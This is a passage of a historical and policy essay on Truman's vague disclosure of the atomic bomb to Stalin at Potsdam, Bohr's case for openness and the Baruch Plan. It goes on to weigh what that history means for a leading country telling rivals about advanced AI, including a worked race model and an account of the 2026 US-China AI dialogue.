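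The bomb gave the United States little leverage. Bernstein thinks it may have helped produce some Soviet concessions, such as the postponement of an election in Bulgaria in August, but it did not loosen the Soviet hold on Eastern Europe. Truman told his budget director in October that he was not sure the bomb could ever be used. Meanwhile the Soviets grew more hostile. Harriman reported from Moscow in November that the sudden appearance of a weapon that offset the Red Army must have revived "their old feeling of insecurity", which he thought partly explained Molotov's aggressiveness in London.

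The main attempt at international control came in June 1946, when the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed an international authority to run most atomic work worldwide, with punishments that no country could veto. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, wanted a ban on atomic weapons first and controls afterwards, and refused to give up the veto. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* recounts that neither side showed any sign of compromising, and the plan had failed by early 1947.

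One week after Baruch's speech, the USSR Council of Ministers set out the work of the design bureau that was to build the bomb. Its *On Development of Soviet Atomic Weapons* (1946) called for two models, the first a counterpart of the plutonium bomb the Americans had tested in New Mexico. The Soviet Union exploded that first model on 29 August 1949. According to Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?*, the CIA had estimated a year earlier that the first Soviet test would probably come in mid-1953. Stalin told the Americans even less about his first bomb than Truman had told him. The Soviets kept quiet because they feared an attack before they had built up a stockpile, and Truman announced the test on 23 September.

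### The Soviet approach to Bohr

In November 1945 Soviet intelligence approached Niels Bohr, who had argued hardest for telling Stalin about the bomb and had since returned to his institute in Copenhagen. Beria (1945), in *Beria's Cover Memo to Stalin on Niels Bohr*, reported that he had sent a colonel, an interpreter and the physicist Yakov Terletsky to Denmark under the pretence of looking for scientific equipment the Germans had stolen. Terletsky met Bohr on 14 and 16 November and told him he was passing through and felt obliged to visit a famous scientist. He then asked questions that Kurchatov and others had prepared in Moscow. Beria sent Stalin the answers with Kurchatov's assessment.

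Beria wrote that he had chosen Bohr because Bohr was known as a progressive and a staunch supporter of international scientific exchange, which "gave us grounds" for the operation. In the memo, he treated Bohr's belief in openness as a weakness his agents could exploit and showed no interest in the political bargain Bohr had in mind. This is evidence against the view that a frank American gesture would have brought a frank reply. But Beria was an intelligence chief doing his job three months after Hiroshima, when no Western government had offered the Soviets anything.

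### What historians make of the silence

Historians who think the United States lost a chance disagree about how much it lost. Chace (1996) argues in *Sharing the Atom Bomb* that there might have been no Cold War if Acheson's effort to put atomic energy under international control had succeeded. Bernstein makes a smaller claim. He counts American wartime secrecy among several missed opportunities to reach limited agreements and to test whether the Soviets would cooperate. He thinks the alliance would have broken down anyway, though perhaps into an uneasy truce with less fear on both sides.

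Bernstein also thinks the fault began with Roosevelt. He quotes the historian Martin Sherwin as saying that if Roosevelt really was "worried to death" about the bomb's effect on relations with the Soviets, he did nothing about it. By this reading, Truman inherited a settled policy of keeping the Soviets out and had been in office for only three months when he met Stalin. Wilson Miscamble, a historian more sympathetic to Truman, asks in *From Roosevelt to Truman* whether Truman continued Roosevelt's foreign policy or sharply reversed it. On telling Stalin about the bomb, at least, the record suggests that he continued it, though he went slightly further than Roosevelt by saying anything at all.

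Alperovitz treats the bomb's diplomatic value as central. This view goes back to the British physicist Patrick Blackett, who called the bombing of Japan the first major operation of the "cold diplomatic war with Russia". *New Evidence on Truman's Decision* (Messer, 1995) supports it with Truman's private papers. At the end of the Potsdam conference, Truman wrote to his wife that Stalin was stalling but did not know that Truman had "an ace in the hole and another one showing". Messer sees the remark to Stalin as a charade by a man who believed he was in a race to finish the war before the Soviets entered it. The letter shows that Truman enjoyed his advantage, but not that he had a plan for using it.

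Bernstein agrees that American leaders expected the bomb to make the Soviets easier to deal with, but he thinks they used it mainly to end the war and would have done so even if the Soviet Union had not existed. He suggests three reasons for Truman's vagueness at Potsdam, which may all be true. Truman probably wanted to delay the Soviet entry into the war. He may also have believed that the bomb would impress the Soviets more if it came without warning. And he had not yet decided on a postwar atomic policy, so he did not want Stalin to press him about sharing secrets.

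The third reason deserves more weight than it usually gets, because it explains why Truman didn't offer talks as well as why he didn't say "atomic". Even if he had followed Stimson's script and put off Stalin's questions, he would have committed himself to a negotiation on which his advisers disagreed, and on which Stimson changed his mind twice between early July and September.

### Whether a full statement would have changed Soviet policy

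Even if Truman had followed the script, told Stalin that the weapon was atomic and proposed talks, Stalin very probably would not have stopped building his own bomb. He had started the project long before, and he kept it going at full speed while his diplomats discussed a ban. In October 1946 the Soviet diplomat A. A. Sobolev privately told one of Baruch's aides that his country wanted to pursue its own policies "without any interference or control from the outside". That objection applies to any inspection, including the kind Bohr thought essential.

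Other evidence from 1946 supports this. The historian Sergey Radchenko obtained papers from Stalin's personal files, most of them about the UN talks at the end of that year, and Holloway introduces them in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. According to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, the papers show that Stalin and Molotov followed the talks carefully but did not necessarily believe an agreement was possible or desirable. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) argues that Stalin would not accept a plan that limited Soviet sovereignty and might preserve the American lead, even briefly. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, conclude that the failure of control was overdetermined, meaning that any of several causes would have been enough. They also warn that historians have done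 relatively little work on the Soviet side.

Nearly all of this evidence dates from after Hiroshima, when Stalin had seen what the bomb could do and who had it, so it cannot prove how he would have answered in July 1945. At the Moscow conference that December, Byrnes was surprised by how readily the Soviets accepted a UN commission on atomic energy, although they insisted that it answer on security matters to the Security Council, where they had a veto. Stalin was evidently willing to talk. A full statement at Potsdam might have started the talks five months earlier and in private, but nothing suggests he would have given up building a bomb in exchange.

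A narrower criticism of Truman is that his evasion deepened Soviet distrust and gained him very little. The second claim is easy to defend. Stalin's agents had already described the bomb in detail, so Truman was mostly hiding what Stalin knew. The Soviets entered the war on 8 August anyway, and General Marshall had concluded at Potsdam that they could march into Manchuria and take almost whatever they wanted there even if Japan surrendered first. Truman's silence did not hold back the Soviet bomb either. Gordin finds that the main obstacles were the shortage of uranium, the ruined state of heavy industry and the competing needs of the civilian economy. An Anglo-American trust run by Groves controlled 97 percent of the world's known uranium, and telling Stalin that the weapon was atomic would not have given him any of it.

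It is harder to show that the evasion itself did much damage. Before the bombing, a committee of project scientists warned that other countries would find it hard to trust a nation that prepared such a weapon in secret and released it suddenly. Soviet veterans later remembered Truman's remark as blackmail. But the diplomats who watched relations worsen in the autumn of 1945 blamed the bomb and the way Washington seemed to be using it. Archibald Clark Kerr, the British ambassador in Moscow, traced Soviet bitterness to the moment when the bomb seemed to become an instrument of American policy. Stalin had also known for years that his allies were hiding the project from him. After that long concealment, a more honest sentence in July 1945, two weeks before Hiroshima, probably would have softened his suspicion only a little.

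### Whether 1944 would have been better

Bohr's proposed time for telling Stalin was better than Truman's, both for the reasons Bohr gave at the time and because Stalin was still putting few resources into his own project. The spying might even have helped, because Stalin could have checked a frank statement against his agents' reports and found it true. In July 1945 he could tell from their reports that Truman was holding back.

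But nobody in power wanted to make the offer. Bernstein concludes that when Roosevelt seemed to agree with Bohr and Frankfurter in their meetings, he was charming them, as he often did with visitors. Roosevelt never expressed interest in Bohr's plan to any of his associates. He ordered an investigation into how Frankfurter had learned of the project. In June 1944, between his first talk with Frankfurter and his meeting with Bohr, he agreed with Churchill to seek control of the ores needed for a bomb. To approach Stalin sincerely, he would have had to change that whole policy and get Churchill's consent.

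Even a sincere offer would probably have stalled over inspection. Stalin ran the kind of closed state that Stimson described at Potsdam, and he might have welcomed a conversation about common responsibility but still refused to let foreigners into his factories. The best argument for approaching him in 1944 is therefore that the Americans had the least to lose then by finding out how he would respond. If he had refused, they would have given up almost nothing that his spies were not already taking, and they would have known more about him before making their postwar plans.

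Bohr never gave up on openness, but he changed the order of the steps. During the war he had expected it to come as part of an agreement on control. In *Bohr Letter to UN* (Bohr, 1950), an open letter published on 9 June 1950, he concluded from the failed negotiations that "a decisive initial step towards openness" had to come first, to create enough confidence for any agreement. He had suggested this privately to American statesmen in 1946 and 1948. He thought the countries that had pioneered the technology should go first, because they had valuable information to offer, and should propose full openness on both sides.

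In his Potsdam paper, Stimson had also wanted openness first, but he had expected it from the Soviets. Bohr wanted the leading country to make the first proposal, and he still had no evidence that Moscow would accept. He admitted in his 1948 memorandum, which the letter quotes, that the plan might appear utopian. By the time he published the letter, the Soviet Union had had its own bomb for nine months.

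## How the episode is used in arguments about informing rivals of advanced AI

Writers on AI policy rarely mention what Truman told Stalin, although many draw on the history around it. They ask, much as Bohr did about the bomb, what the government of a country that leads in transformative AI should tell its rivals. Transformative AI means AI able to change economies and the balance of power as much as the largest technological changes of the past.

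Zaidi and Dafoe give Potsdam one sentence in a study of about 70 pages, writing that Truman "dodged the issue" of informing the Soviet Union clearly and that his next opportunity came after the war. They use this as an example of how much atomic policy depended on personality, and say that Truman let such opportunities pass for no clear reason. That last claim is too strong, since Byrnes later explained why Truman was vague at Potsdam. Zaidi and Dafoe do not argue that a franker statement would have changed Soviet policy, and their view that the failure of international control was overdetermined suggests that it would have made no difference.

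Hatz's *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to advise on AI, but does not discuss Truman's conversation with Stalin at Potsdam. A company blog post, Rebellion Research's *Artificial Intelligence Cold War*, opens with the episode but misstates the history, saying that Stalin's spies had been reporting for months when they had been doing so for years. The serious arguments about informing a rival therefore rest on the wider atomic history, and most of the people who make them have not applied them to Truman's remark.

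### The case for telling a rival early

One argument for disclosure is that the rival will find out anyway. Ord studied Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project and, in Hatz's summary, concluded that even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, key ideas about AI would leak at a similar rate, so rival teams would stay close behind. He therefore argued that developers should not put off safety research until just before they build powerful AI, because a secret lead would leave them little time for it. The same reasoning weakens the case for hiding a capability from a rival government, though that was not his subject.

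Scientists in different countries can also reach the same idea without spies. Ord recounts that after the discovery of fission became public in January 1939, Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Oppenheimer each saw the possibility of a chain reaction within about a week of one another. Leo Szilard, who had thought of it in 1933, tried to persuade Fermi and Joliot-Curie to keep quiet, but Joliot-Curie's team published. Technical knowledge spread less evenly. The Americans failed for two years to see that a uranium bomb using slow neutrons would fizzle, until the British explained the problem and its solution. A leading country may therefore lose little by admitting that a capability exists, though it may lose a great deal by explaining how it works.

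Disclosure might also correct a rival's guesses. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. Two governments could reach different conclusions about who is stronger, and both could enter a war expecting to win. Officials who lack information can badly misjudge even their own country's strength. Zaidi and Dafoe describe an American war plan of January 1946 that called for 196 atomic bombs, when the country had only about seven even at the end of that year. The planners did not know the size of their own stockpile, and a foreign government would usually have even less information.

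Negotiators also need some agreed facts. Zaidi and Dafoe show how Groves won arguments about how long the American monopoly would last by pointing out that his opponents lacked secret information. They conclude that secrecy often undermines trust and leads to poor decisions, but they allow an exception for diplomatic openings that a nationalistic public would punish, such as Nixon's approach to China. This exception favours telling a rival government about the capability in private, as Bohr proposed in 1944, over announcing it to the world.

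### What disclosure can cost

A government that starts talks may lose leverage. Zaidi and Dafoe note that talks on control could, while they lasted, weaken whatever diplomatic pressure the bomb exerted. They cite the historian John Lewis Gaddis, who thinks Truman gave up a bargaining advantage by committing the United States to international control in late 1945 before getting anything in return. The advantage was probably small, since the United States had won few concessions with the bomb that autumn.

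Disclosure can also help the rival catch up, sometimes unintentionally. The Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies of a Russian translation of the Smyth Report. The first American edition mentioned an unexpected problem with the plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington State. Groves removed the reference from the second edition. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the Soviets compared the two editions and noticed the change, which may have helped their programme.

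The hardest problem is the transparency-security trade-off, in which information detailed enough to reassure a rival may also make the country that gives it more vulnerable. Zaidi and Dafoe take this idea from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman and apply it to the Soviet Union. Inspectors with enough access to rule out a secret bomb programme would also have learned the locations of mines and factories, which American bombers could then have attacked. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any monitoring that would have satisfied Washington without looking to Moscow like a threat to the Soviet Union's existence.

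A country that wanted to prove it had a dangerous AI system would face a similar difficulty. Its rival might not believe a description and might ask to test the system, but extensive testing could help the rival copy it. Even sharing safety methods can be risky. In a study that Hatz summarises, Jeffrey Ding found that when the United States cooperated with Russia and China on nuclear safety, the more complex technologies required close technical work and a high degree of trust, because each side risked revealing sensitive information. Truman avoided this trade-off at Potsdam by saying too little to reassure Stalin or expose anything.

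A clear statement could also frighten a rival into attacking. Rendall and colleagues doubt that either the United States or China would start a war over AI that still seemed harmless. They think an attack would become more likely if one side could see that the other's AI was rapidly improving itself, because it might fear losing power permanently.

### How information can make a race riskier

Some researchers use mathematical models to study how competitors in a technology race decide how much risk to take. Hatz describes a model by Stafford and colleagues that combines features of a nuclear arms race and a race for patents. In the model, closely matched competitors were particularly dangerous. If that is right, telling a rival that it has nearly caught up could do harm.

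An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a leading country always develops AI carefully, and a follower can either be careful or rush. Rushing saves the follower six months but carries a 40 per cent chance of a disaster that leaves both countries with nothing. The follower values winning at 100 points and coming second at 50. It is either three months or a year behind.

If the follower is careful, it comes second and gets 50 points. If it is three months behind and hurries, it wins unless there is a disaster, so hurrying is worth 60 per cent of 100, or 60 points. If it is a year behind, it comes second even if it hurries, so hurrying is worth only 60 per cent of 50, or 30 points.

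| What the follower believes | Value of care | Value of haste | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is certainly three months behind | 50 | 60 | Haste |
| It is certainly a year behind | 50 | 30 | Care |
| Both are equally likely | 50 | 45 | Care |
| There is an 80 per cent chance that it is three months behind | 50 | 54 | Haste |

In this example, the follower hurries once it puts the chance of a close race above two-thirds, so whether disclosure helps depends on what the follower already believes. A follower that thinks gaps of three months and a year are equally likely will be careful. If the leader truthfully reveals that the gap is only three months, the follower will hurry, and the chance of disaster will rise from zero to 40 per cent. But a follower that is already fairly sure the race is close will hurry even when it is a year behind, and learning the truth would make it careful.

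The example assumes that the follower believes the leader. But a leader with a short lead would have good reason to claim a long one, so the follower would want proof, and providing it brings back the transparency-security trade-off. The example also leaves out the leader's response, and the danger would be greater if the leader hurried too.

A race of this sort fits AI better than the atomic bomb. Stalin could hurry his programme without much risk of an accident that would destroy both countries. Rendall and colleagues think hurried development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) could end with humans losing control of it, a danger they think earlier arms races did not have.

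### Where AI differs from the bomb

In 1945 the American government ran the Manhattan Project, so Truman could decide what to say about it. Private companies now build most advanced AI, and they announce much of what it can do. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic disclosed that Mythos Preview, a model it had not generally released, had found thousands of unknown security flaws in every major operating system and web browser. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) uses the case to show how much offensive power one firm can now create. The case also shows that a rival government can learn of a new capability from a company's announcement before any president has decided to disclose it.

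Public releases give a rival only partial information about a company's AI. Chinese researchers can test a model that anyone can use, but not a stronger one that a company keeps for itself or shares with a few partners. They may know that such a model exists without knowing how good it is or how the company made it. Truman, by contrast, did not tell Stalin the name or nature of the weapon, which are the facts an AI company is most likely to advertise.

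It may be impossible to tell when AI becomes decisive. An article from the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point, describes how American and British aircraft detected the first Soviet atomic test by collecting radioactive particles on paper filters. It argues that neither side will have an equivalent way to detect superintelligence, and that even its developers may recognise it only gradually. Truman knew from the Trinity test that his weapon worked, and the bombing of Hiroshima soon proved it to everyone else. A leader who made a similar claim about AI might be wrong about what their country had, and the rival might have no way to check.

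Competitors can copy AI in ways that were impossible with the bomb. In distillation, a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers, which can give it some of the stronger model's abilities without access to its design. Dodge and Hochberg say that DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose low-cost model surprised investors in January 2025, almost certainly trained that model on the outputs of Western models. They offer no evidence for this, and they acknowledge that Anthropic's Claude wrote most of the section containing the claim. If they are right, an American company can pass on some of a model's abilities by selling access to it. Rivals can't distill a model that stays inside the company, though spies could still steal it.

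These differences make a full account of a country's AI harder to give and to verify. Hatz reports Mauricio Baker's argument that verifying AI agreements could become manageable if governments concentrated on hardware, such as computer chips, and prepared the methods early. A country could then reveal how much computing power it had without revealing how it trained its models. But other researchers in Hatz's review warn that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material, and that anyone who obtains the files containing a trained model can spread it.

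### The American and Chinese talks of 2026

The US and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI, but they have said little about what they will tell each other. President Donald Trump visited China from 13 to 15 May 2026. On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that Trump and President Xi Jinping had agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) thought the long-term prospects for cooperation were promising. Specialists in *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a DigiChina forum hosted by Stanford, were less sure what the new channels would achieve.

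In July Reuters reported that the United States and China planned to hold talks on AI in September, their first on the subject under the Trump administration (Washington Examiner, *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, 2026). China's commerce ministry confirmed that the two sides held the talks as part of a round of trade negotiations in the United States (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

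Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) announced that the two countries would exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, hold the next round in November, and set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents. The White House also announced the dialogue and the November meeting. It added that both countries had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Sarah Kreps, a Cornell political scientist, told ABC News that both countries wanted to avoid a catastrophe but valued AI too much as a competitive tool to take strong joint action.

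On 11 November, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quoted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying the dialogue had begun. Six days later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the November round as due. Bessent wanted each side to be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its models, but neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel for these warnings or what would happen after one was sent.

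These announcements don't commit either country to tell the other about a new capability. The incident channel would carry news after something had gone wrong, while Bohr wanted the governments to talk before the weapon existed. The dialogue is closer to his proposal, because officials can use it to discuss a coming danger without revealing technical details.

### Whether to wait, share or refuse

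*Before parity*, an essay written a month before the May summit, takes the Soviet Union as its model and argues that credible talks about controlling AI will have to wait until China has comparable capabilities. Until then, it recommends that developers observe a "defensive catch-up period" when a new model crosses a defined threshold, and that China promise to do the same if it takes the lead. The United States could also let major Chinese firms have Anthropic's engineers test their software with Mythos. The firms would get help fixing their security flaws without getting the model. This plan would require Washington to tell Beijing much more about the capability than Truman told Stalin.

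Atomic history gives the essay some support. In Hatz's account, Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, argue that the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop the weapons spreading. They conclude from the Soviet rejection of the Baruch Plan that a rival will consider an AI agreement unfair if it locks in one country's lead.

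But waiting for parity gave nuclear arsenals time to grow. The superpowers agreed the treaty in 1968, nineteen years after the first Soviet test. Zaidi and Dafoe put the number of nuclear weapons at fewer than 20 in 1947 and more than 10,000 by 1959. The wait could be much shorter with AI. *Before parity* cites an estimate by Anthropic's founder that Chinese and open-source developers could match Mythos within six to twelve months. A newer American model might be ahead again by then, so it is unclear when the two countries would count as equal.

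Dodge and Hochberg reject AI arms control altogether. They argue that China would cheat while American law would make the United States comply, and that China wants an agreement because it is behind and would gain if others slowed down. They also think inspection would be useless, because the same model can switch from writing a legal brief to writing a fraudulent email without any visible change. They would rather deny China advanced chips, manufacturing tools and expertise.

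Dodge and Hochberg's point about inspection is a strong objection to a treaty limiting what AI can do, but a weaker one to a private warning, which a government can give without trusting its rival to keep any promise. Where full verification is impossible, several researchers in Hatz's review recommend smaller measures from the Cold War, such as regular exchanges of information and contacts between experts. Dodge and Hochberg would probably distrust these measures too, since they think an unscrupulous country can use an agreement to learn about its rival's weapons. That danger grows with the technical detail a government shares, and a warning that a dangerous model exists need not contain much.
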